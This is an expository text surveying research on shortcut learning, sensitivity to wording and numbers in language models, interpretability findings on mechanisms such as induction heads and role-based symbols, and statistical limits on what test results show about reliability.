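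Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested this by changing the order of the alphabet. If b and m swap places, the alphabet begins a, m, c, d and later runs k, l, b, n. If "amc" changes to "amd", "klb" should change to "kln", because n now follows b. Someone who relies on the familiar alphabet will answer "klc". Beger and colleagues summarise this study and a similar one by Damian Hodel and Jevin West as showing that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on variations that made no difference to people.

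Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that models could also solve the altered problems if they could write and run code to track the letters' positions. On this view, the models could form the analogy but were bad at counting through an unfamiliar sequence, much as o3 found the rule for some images but misread the grid. A critic can answer that the code does part of the task and that people solved the problems without it. But people can look back at a printed alphabet as often as they like to check a letter's position.

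The disagreement is partly about which skills belong to analogical reasoning. To answer correctly, a model must both recognise that the problem calls for the next letter and find that letter. A tester can check separately whether it can find the letter by asking which one follows b in the altered alphabet. If a model reliably answers n but still changes "klb" to "klc", its difficulty is not with finding the next letter.

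## Correct answers from surface cues

A model that changes "klb" to "klc" has used the ordinary alphabet, which would give the right answer in almost any other problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of neural networks are like this. The network has found a shortcut, such as using colour to tell oranges from avocados, that works until conditions change.

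Animals and people take shortcuts too. Rats once found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was odd because rats barely see colour.

### Why training rewards the wrong feature

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer predicted shape, its accuracy fell to chance.

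At least three rules fit the training pictures. One uses shape, another uses position, and a third counts white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller. Training only compares the network's output with the label, so it rewards all three equally.

It also does little to teach the network a second rule once the first one works. With the logarithmic error measure described earlier, the adjustment to the weights is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. At the start, *p* is about 0.5. Once position alone has raised it to 0.99, the adjustments are about 50 times smaller, and the network may never learn much about shape. Similarly, animals that have learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fail to learn that a second signal predicts it too.

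A network's design partly determines which rule it learns first. A convolutional network could not have used position in this way, because it applies the same weights at every position.

An ordinary test set can't show which rule a network has learned, and neither can more data from the same source, just as consecutive pairs couldn't distinguish the two number rules. Most photographs of cows show grass, for example, so a network can learn to detect grass instead of cows no matter how many such photographs it sees. Pictures with stars and moons of random sizes would reveal whether a network is counting pixels, but only if someone thinks to test for that.

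Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network that relies on surface cues does generalise, but not in the way people intended. For example, some image classifiers extend what they learned to an abstract pattern of curves and lines, which they confidently label "guitar".

### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image networks recognise objects by shape, as many researchers had assumed and as most people would say they do themselves when they see a cat. The test set shape against texture. They used a program that gives one picture the surface appearance of another to produce 1,280 images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

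People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified the same images.

| Solver | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
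| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, which were common because many of the images were hard to recognise. But the gap between people and networks is too wide to be explained by this omission. The researchers also used only objects and textures that all four networks could classify in the original pictures.

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. They trained a new ResNet-50 on these images, and it chose the shape 81% of the time. The network's design was the same, so the preference for texture had come largely from the training data.

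The new network was better with most kinds of distorted image, although it had not trained on any of them. It also transferred well to ordinary photographs, where its five best guesses included the correct label 82.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a network trained on such photographs. The ordinary network scored only 16.4% on the repainted images by the same measure. Training on both sets, then further on photographs, gave slightly better results on photographs than the usual method. Removing a shortcut therefore need not reduce accuracy, but the researchers had to know which shortcut to remove.

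Later networks have come closer to human vision, as Geirhos and others reported in a 2021 follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*.

### Does predicting people mean seeing as they do?

Some vision scientists regard deep networks as the best models of human vision because they classify photographs more accurately than other models and better predict people's errors and brain activity. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object that these comparisons don't show which features produce the good predictions. In ordinary photographs, cat shapes come with cat fur, so a network that goes by fur will usually predict the answers of a person who goes by shape.

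Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one feature at a time, as in the elephant-skin experiment, and see whether people and networks respond alike. They say networks explain almost none of the results psychologists have obtained this way.

Defenders can reply that this criticism applies to particular trained networks. Retraining ResNet-50 changed its preference without changing its design, and other differences may disappear in the same way. In 2021, Valerio Biscione and Bowers himself reported that convolutional networks don't automatically recognise an object after it moves to another part of the image, but can learn to. Networks also reproduce some psychological effects. Kim and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained on natural scenes show closure, the tendency to treat a broken outline as a complete shape. Biscione and Bowers later described the evidence on this kind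 of visual grouping as mixed.

Another reply is that a network makes a prediction for any photograph, while many psychological theories cover only the experiments that inspired them, so giving up the networks would mean losing this breadth. Bowers and colleagues could accept this and still say that a broad range of predictions doesn't explain anything if the network makes them for the wrong reasons.

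The objection also matters to someone who only wants a dependable classifier, because knowing that a classifier agrees with people on ordinary photographs does little to help predict when it will disagree with them.

### Reading the hospital instead of the lungs

Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals. It did well on new scans from those hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from others. The network had learned to tell the hospital systems apart almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that one hospital placed in the picture. Pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, so the network could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

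To see how accurate such a guess can appear, suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans, with 300 from patients with pneumonia at A and only 10 at B. A classifier ignores the lungs and gives every scan from A the same high score and every scan from B the same low score. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counting as half.

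- The patient with pneumonia comes from A with probability 300/310, or 96.8%.
- The patient without pneumonia comes from B with probability 990/1,690, or 58.6%.
- Both are true 56.7% of the time, and the classifier then ranks the two correctly.
- The two come from the same hospital 42.0% of the time, which counts as half, or 21.0%.

The total is about 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. At a third hospital without the token, every scan gets the same score, so the result falls to 50%.

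It is also 50% within hospital A and within hospital B. Developers could therefore detect this shortcut without collecting new scans, by calculating the score for each hospital separately. That only works if they suspect the hospital. A similar shortcut might involve the scanner type or the department, so they would have to separate the scans by those as well.

A patient at hospital A really is more likely to have pneumonia, so the hospital is a reasonable basis for the classifier's prediction. But the doctor there already knows which hospital it is, and orders the X-ray to learn about this patient's lungs.

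Removing the token may not be enough. Amazon once developed a program for ranking job applicants that learned from past decisions to prefer men. Removing the applicants' names didn't solve the problem, because the program could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

Language models learn to predict text, so they might favour answers that are common in text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this with tasks where it shouldn't matter how common the answer is. One task was to decode a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding it means moving every letter back, whether or not the result makes sense.

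GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not.

We can think of the model as combining its letter-by-letter decoding with how common each answer is in text. Suppose the decoding favours the right answer over a wrong one by three to one, but the wrong answer is ten times as common. Together, these favour the wrong answer by ten to three. Perfect decoding would rule out the wrong answer, however common it was. The model's knowledge of text therefore does the most harm when its decoding is unreliable.

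When GPT-4 decodes a message incorrectly, its answer often looks fine to a reader who can't decode the message. For example, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the message meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

The task itself can also be rare. The apocalypse message used a shift of 12 letters. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet, and GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly with that shift. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

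In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether these effects would disappear in one of the first models trained to reason at length. They repeated several of the tests with OpenAI's o1-preview. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model was much better than GPT-4, but its gap between likely and unlikely answers was larger, at 45 percentage points compared with 38.

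The effect of rare tasks shrank much more. On the original tests, o1-preview did about as well on the rare version of each task as on the common one. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first (99.9% against 100%), though it wrote far more reasoning to do so. These high scores hid a weakness on rare tasks that reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word began with "i", the model was better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order.

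McCoy and colleagues suggest running ordinary code for tasks such as shift ciphers, because a program shifts letters the same way however likely the result is. Current models can often run such code, so a user may never see the effect of likelihood on a cipher. The effect is harder to avoid in tasks that ordinary code can't do, such as summarising a report with an unusual conclusion.

### Changing the names and numbers

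GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 primary-school word problems. It is public, so models may have seen the test questions in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 of the questions and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers, keeping the solution steps the same. They also made a version in which each problem contained an extra clause that sounded relevant but wasn't.

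| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in a maths problem lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the 25 models they tested weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data.

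The drops in the third column are small, which led to a dispute about statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared the 50 new scores with the original one as if the original were exact. But the original score came from only 100 questions, so its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100), or about 2 percentage points for o1-preview's 96%. A true rate of 92.7% would be compatible with that score.

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued for a test that allows for uncertainty on both sides. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results aren't statistically significant under those assumptions, but say that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

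The simple calculation ignores the fact that every new question is a variant of an old one. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the models again and took this into account. For each model they estimated

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × V + *u*,

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and *u* is the difficulty of the underlying question. If changing the names and numbers makes no difference, *b* is zero. They repeated the estimate on 2,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much *b* varied.

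Performance changed significantly in only eight of the 20 models. About one would be expected to change by chance, so the effect is probably real for some models, but it isn't universal. In five of the eight, it disappeared with each of the four other prompts tested, including two that asked for a Python function instead of a written solution.

The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them similar. Adjusting for the larger numbers removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Some of the models may have followed the right steps but made mistakes in arithmetic.

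A drop of two or three points is too small to detect reliably with 100 original questions, so a result that isn't significant doesn't prove there is no effect. But the evidence doesn't support a general claim that models fail when the numbers change, since GPT-4o's score hardly changed in the original study.

### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, and these statistical objections don't explain it. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190. Llama3-8B and o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, generally didn't help.

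In March 2026, the forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reported a test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used 945 new questions with irrelevant clauses, written by Opus, because Apple had not released the original ones. At first the models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose added clause a reasonable person might take into account. On the remaining 117 questions, scores fell by between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from no drop.

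The post concludes that the models had made a sensible guess. People rarely mention a fact for no reason, so someone who brings up small kiwis may want them left out. It also says the original findings no longer describe the best models. But the drop also disappeared for GPT-4o, which was the same version as in 2024. If the result is right, the questions were at fault from the start, and newer training explains little of the change.

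The post's filtering method weakens this conclusion. A language model classified which clauses were ambiguous, and it may have removed the clauses that mislead language models. One of the rejected clauses was "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which most shoppers would ignore when working out today's bill. Filtering with Opus kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero, but the same concern applies because Opus is also a language model.

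Some of the original mistakes are also hard to excuse. One question asked what Liam should pay *now* for school supplies, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off. Neither study reports how people answered, so we don't know how many would have subtracted the kiwis or the 10%. Giving people the same questions would be the obvious way to decide which clauses are fair.

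For now, the 2026 result makes it unlikely that clearly irrelevant facts still lower good models' scores on simple arithmetic by 20 or 30 points. When a fact might matter, the models tend to use it without a clarifying question, so a user who didn't intend that will get a wrong answer.

### Same question, different wording

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey many similar findings. Models can change their answers when the same facts come in a different order or when an equivalent question has different wording, and a number given early can pull their later estimates towards it. Newer models such as o1-mini solve many standard puzzles about what other people believe, but small changes to the puzzles can still make them fail.

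In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* (2026), Marcus cites the survey as evidence that the newest systems still have major problems with reasoning. The survey is better evidence of how varied these problems are than of how common they still are. It collects failures by design and doesn't measure how often current systems fail. Many of the studies it covers also tested GPT-4 or earlier models.

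Models still seem somewhat sensitive to wording. Długosz and colleagues cite work by Sclar and others in 2024, and by Alhetelah and Ahmad in 2026, in which changes of format altered scores regardless of the model's size or family. In other work from 2025, changing the capitalisation or the separator was enough. Griffiths and colleagues, however, write that today's models "do not exhibit extreme sensitivity to wording or formatting". They base this on everyday experience with chatbots, where people often don't notice small differences between answers that a test marking each answer right or wrong would pick up.

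Users can check for shortcuts by asking an important question in several ways. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Even if they agree, the model may be using a shortcut that still works after the rewording. The X-ray classifier, for example, would give the same answer for a brighter or slightly rotated copy of a scan as long as it could still detect the token.

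## What has been found inside the networks

Looking inside the X-ray classifier might have revealed that it relied on the metal token. Anyone who has a network's files can record what every unit does, so researchers can try to work out how the network reaches an answer and whether that method would work on new cases.

### Reading activity and changing it

In a transformer, each token starts out as a vector, and each layer adds to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention heads, components that bring in information from other positions in the text. A large model has thousands of these heads.

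The simplest way to study these vectors is with a probe, a small separate model. Researchers record the vectors for many inputs and train the probe to predict some property from them, such as whether a noun is a subject or an object. If the probe succeeds on new vectors, the vectors contain that information.

However, the network may not use the information a probe finds. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that probes can pick up properties irrelevant to the network's task, even ones that vary at random in the data. The same caveat applies to the vectors for grid puzzles.

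To find out what the network uses, researchers change its activity and watch the output. In patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy a component's activity from one run into the other. If the answer changes as expected, this can show that the component can affect the answer. In ablation, they disable a component and check whether performance drops, which can show that the answer depends on it.

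### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has started to repeat. Given A B … A, it predicts B. In the simplest version, two heads in different layers do this together:

1. The first head adds to each token's vector a note of which token came before it, so the vector for B now includes "follows A".
2. When A turns up again, the second head searches for a vector with the note "follows A" and finds B.
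3. The second head copies B to the current position, which makes B the more likely prediction.

Because A and B can be any tokens, this is a simple rule over variables. Marcus's network could not complete "a blicket is a", but an induction head would match the last "a" to the first and predict the token that followed it, "blicket". It would also continue "a dog chased a" with "dog", since it matches tokens without regard to meaning. In a full model, other components can outweigh its prediction.

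An induction head can't complete the patterns that Marcus played to infants. Someone who has heard "ga na ga" and "li ti li" may expect "wo fe" to end with "wo". But "fe" has not occurred before, so the head has no earlier continuation to copy.

### From words to roles and back

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism by which Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, solves these patterns. Each prompt contained two complete examples and a third without its last word, all made from randomly chosen English tokens. The model got 95% of 2,000 prompts right.

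Suppose the prompt is "cup lamp cup, tree salt tree, boat rain", so that the answer is "boat". Yang and colleagues propose that the model finds it in three stages:

1. At the third word of each example, heads in the early layers look back to the matching word. They pass on where the match was, not which word it was. "Cup" and "tree" now both carry the same label, which we can call A.
2. In the middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt look at the third word of each example, find A both times, and predict A.
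3. In later layers, other heads look up which word has the role A in the unfinished example, and retrieve "boat".

To test this, they needed to separate a word from its role. A second prompt can use the same words in the ABB pattern, such as "lamp cup cup, salt tree tree, rain boat". The answer is again "boat", and the examples again end in "cup" and "tree". If the heads carried only words, copying their output from the second prompt into the first should make no difference. If they carried roles, the first prompt should now lead to "rain", the second word of its unfinished example. Copying the output did push the model towards "rain", at the positions and in the order of layers expected from the first two stages. A similar test, which swapped the words but kept the pattern, located the third stage.

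Yang and colleagues confirmed by ablation that the model needed these heads. When they disabled the most important heads for any one stage, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Disabling unimportant heads in the same layers had this effect only once almost all of them were disabled. The second-stage heads were largely different from ordinary induction heads, and the correlation between the scores for the two roles was only 0.13.

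Both sides of the debate can cite this result. The model learned the three stages without having them built in, which counts against the view that such machinery has to be innate. But what it learned looks a lot like the symbols and rules that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought necessary.

The symbols are only approximate, because the vectors for roles still carry some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the subject matter of an argument can interfere with a model's logic, as with the whales and lizards. Their patching experiments used just 20 prompts at a time, all of which the model had answered correctly. The three stages may therefore explain the model's correct answers but not the 5% it gets wrong.

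### Variety in the training data

Llama3's training text is too large and uncontrolled to trace where this mechanism came from, so Li and Webb trained transformers of about 90 million weights from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns, with one example per prompt (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, 2026).

To measure how much each network relied on roles, they edited its vectors. At the third word of an ABA example, they subtracted the average ABA vector and added the average ABB vector. The "flip rate" is how often the network then gave the answer that the other pattern requires.

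| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different prompts | near 0% |
| 100,000 different prompts | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 50 words | 0% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, two patterns | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, ten patterns | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| Any word can play either role | 98% |
| Each word always plays the same role | near 0% |

The network trained on only 200 prompts failed on new ones, so its low flip rate is unsurprising. The network with a vocabulary of 100 words and two patterns is more worrying, because it was at least 95% accurate on new prompts but showed little sign of a mechanism based on roles.

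The last row of the table shows how this can happen. If half the words only fill role A and the other half only fill role B, a network can learn which words fill which role and ignore the pattern. Networks trained this way scored almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. When Li and Webb swapped the words' roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with a larger vocabulary still did well.

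The design of the network mattered much less. A plain network with no attention heads also reached a flip rate of 100%, although it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach its best accuracy. These results are some of the clearest evidence that networks can learn a rule over variables from varied data, though it took a lot of data, with two million prompts for each network in the vocabulary experiments.

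The small transformers also reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found. They had heads that labelled words with roles, but lacked the heads that predict the next role and look up its word. Instead, they gradually rotated the vectors for the last two words, depending on the pattern, until the right word was in the position from which the network reads its output. So two transformers can learn the same task but apply its rule in different ways.

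### Memorising first, generalising later

The networks with the smallest vocabularies did eventually develop the role-based mechanism, but only when trained long after their scores had levelled off. Li and Webb compare this to "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly begins to generalise after much more training.

The best-understood case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small one-layer transformer that learned to do this. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gave the right answers for those pairs but got most of the others wrong. After thousands more training steps, it could add the others too.

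By then it had a general method. It represented each number as an angle on a circle and combined the angles with rules from trigonometry, such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

Turning a wheel by one angle and then by another adds the two angles, and a full turn brings the wheel back to where it started. The task requires both properties, so the method works for every pair, including the 70% that the network had not seen. It is still limited to these 113 numbers, because each has its own vector and the network has none for 114.

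In modular addition, the ordinary test score was low until the general method took over, so the change was visible in the score. Li and Webb's networks already scored above 95% before the change, and only editing the vectors revealed it.

### Addition from many partial rules

A language model does not necessarily use such a neat method for ordinary sums. In *Arithmetic without algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined several models, including Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. They found what they call a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of units that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and make matching answers more likely.

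Partial rules can together give an exact answer. Suppose that, when a network adds 47 and 38, some units respond to the rough size of the numbers and favour answers from 80 to 89, while others respond to the last digits and favour answers ending in 5. Only 85 gets support from both groups.

A model that works like this has done more than memorise sums, and it may well answer ones that never appeared in its training data. But each partial rule covers only certain numbers, and nothing guarantees that the rules will cover much larger ones. The school method of adding column by column and carrying works for numbers of any length. A language model that writes out its working can use that method, and then needs the partial rules only for single columns.

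### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts the movements of planets has learned the law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

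F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the network some further training to predict this force, on the theory that a network that already used gravity would need few examples. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

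They then trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. On five samples, the program returned five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the predictions came from a much simpler method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

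The five formulas may not correspond to anything in the network, since a program that fits a formula to erratic predictions will produce something odd. But the erratic predictions are evidence that the network had no law of gravity to apply. It hadn't needed one to predict the simulated orbits, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. Every orbit was therefore an ellipse, and one can predict an ellipse by extending the curve.

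Networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on the board game Othello also seem to have learned only what the training rewarded. Nearly all the moves the networks predicted were legal. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong, but the board it produced frequently had the same legal moves as the real one.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the network's failure to learn the law of gravity to the design of the experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so two neighbouring positions started out as unrelated as two random words. Even after training, the vectors representing the bins captured their positions only roughly, and the network couldn't have calculated the force without accurate distances.

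Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the actual coordinates, adding noise during training to make the networks more robust. They then varied the number of past positions in a network's input, and probed for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse.

| Past positions visible | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

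A standard approximation shows why two positions lead to forces. If **r** is a planet's position, **a** its acceleration and Δ*t* the time between observations, then

**r**(next) ≈ 2**r**(now) − **r**(previous) + **a**Δ*t*².

A network given two positions needs only the acceleration, which depends on the force, to predict the next one. Given 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse instead of working out the acceleration.

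This was a success for inductive bias, but the researchers chose the bias because they already knew the physics. They also read the vectors but did not change them. The network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately because it was less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. The sun always had the same mass in their simulations, and its mass cannot be inferred from two positions, so such a network could not have adjusted for a heavier sun.

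### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the images they liked and a program produced variations of the networks behind them. The second had the same design, but Kumar and colleagues started it with random weights and trained it in the usual way to copy the skull.

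The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but they differ internally. Because the only input is a position, the researchers could display each unit's activity as an image. In the first network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and separate units dealt with features such as the eyes and mouth. In the second, the units showed jumbled patterns, and symmetry appeared only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the first network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the second distorted the picture.

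Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network has separate machinery for things that follow one rule, such as the two halves of a face. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. The researchers suspect that large language models have the same problem, and that it limits their creativity and ability to learn, especially on subjects with little training data.

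The skull example can't establish this, because the two networks agree on every pixel and so neither generalises better. Their internal differences matter only when someone wants to alter the picture or build on it. Training on a single picture gives a network little reason to represent symmetry in general, though Li and Webb's results suggest that more varied training might give it one.

The evidence from language models is weaker. When asked three times to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 correctly answered 9 each time. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different mechanisms for the two sums, but it could have used the same mechanism, with the animal words interfering. They also say that a model can stop making such mistakes and still be fractured inside. If so, correct answers can't count against their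 hypothesis, and only evidence from inside a large model could. The attention heads in Llama3-70B are some evidence against it, since the model reused them for arbitrary words.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Like Goodale and Mascarenhas, Vegner and colleagues object that researchers often confuse systematic behaviour, which most tests measure, with the systematic representations that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. A network has such representations if it builds "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" from the same parts.

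A network's behaviour on a test is good evidence about its representations only if it couldn't have passed the test in some other way. Vegner and colleagues judge tests by a scale that the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. "Weak" systematicity means handling new combinations of words when each word is in a grammatical position where it has already appeared, while "strong" systematicity means handling words in new positions, as in the "hedgehog" test. Many popular tests require only the weak kind. With most large language models, outsiders can't tell which kind a test requires.

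A network that fails a good test may still have systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kobayashi and others in which a transformer had to recombine hidden quantities. A probe could read the quantities from the transformer's vectors, but the transformer still failed on unfamiliar combinations. It succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that received those quantities directly.

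Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, report a similar gap in ordinary language models. They tested 12 models from four families, with 2 billion to 14 billion weights, on what can be inferred from adjective-noun phrases. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Probes did better than chance in all the models, while the models' own answers varied greatly. On one of the three tasks, further training to follow instructions lowered a Llama 2 model's score from 78 to 18 out of 100.

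Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models contain the relevant knowledge but don't always express it. Part of the gap may have a different cause, because some models probably gave the same answer to every question. On the task where Llama 2 fell to 18, three different models scored exactly 78.49. On the elephant task, five scored exactly 33.33, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer if half the correct answers were "yes". A high score may therefore reflect no more ability than a low one. For two of the tasks, the researchers also trained the probes on the correct answers, so the probes may have learned to work out the answers from information that the models never combined. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use what the probes found.

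### From one mechanism to new inputs

The work on Llama3-70B is good evidence that the model will complete an ABA pattern made of words it has never seen together, because the heads respond to where a match occurs and did so for words chosen at random. It is weaker evidence that the model will succeed with longer patterns, which Yang and colleagues did not test, and almost no evidence that it will reason well about a contract.

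Finding a mechanism in one model is also weak evidence that other models have it. Li and Webb's transformers applied the same rule through a different mechanism, and whether they used roles at all depended on the training data. Anyone who wants to rely on a mechanism has to look for it in the model they are using, and look again after any further training.

Even within one model, the mechanism may not produce every answer. A network could use roles for most words but fall back on a word's usual role when that word has a strong one. Researchers can check for this by testing the model on inputs like Li and Webb's swapped roles and editing the vectors on those inputs.

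It is easier to draw a conclusion from finding a shortcut than from finding a relevant feature. If altering the units that detect a metal token changes an X-ray classifier's output, developers know of at least one kind of scan on which it will go wrong. Finding units that detect fluid in the lungs would be encouraging, but the classifier might also have units that detect the token.

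## What test results can justify about reliance

A hospital considering an X-ray classifier usually has its test scores but knows little about how it works inside. The scores measure its performance on past scans, but the hospital wants to know how often it will be wrong about future ones. Statistical methods can estimate this error rate, but only under conditions that, though simple, are hard to meet.

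### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. A single failure among the 1,000 would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

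Establishing a very low failure rate takes an enormous number of tests. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show by testing alone that it meets this target, an aircraft would have to fly for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a catastrophe.

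The tests also have to be independent. GSM-Symbolic, for example, contains 50 versions of each of 100 questions. If a model that can solve one version can always solve the other 49, passing all 5,000 questions is no stronger evidence than passing 100, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.06%.

Finally, the test questions have to be clear and the official answers correct. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from 15 popular tests to remove ambiguities and wrong official answers. They found that these flaws had been hiding real failures, and that leading models of the time still got some elementary word problems wrong. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, people expect even a perfect model to score about 98% and can easily blame the test for a model's own mistakes.

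### When the mix of cases changes

The bound holds only if the cases in use come from the same source as the tests, in the same proportions. Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that the system fails on cases of kind *x*, and suppose that no kind is more than 50 times as common in use as it was in testing. Then

failure rate in use = Σ p_use(*x*) × *f*(*x*) ≤ 50 × Σ p_test(*x*) × *f*(*x*).

The sum on the right is the failure rate under test conditions. If that rate is at most 0.3%, the failure rate in use is at most 15%.

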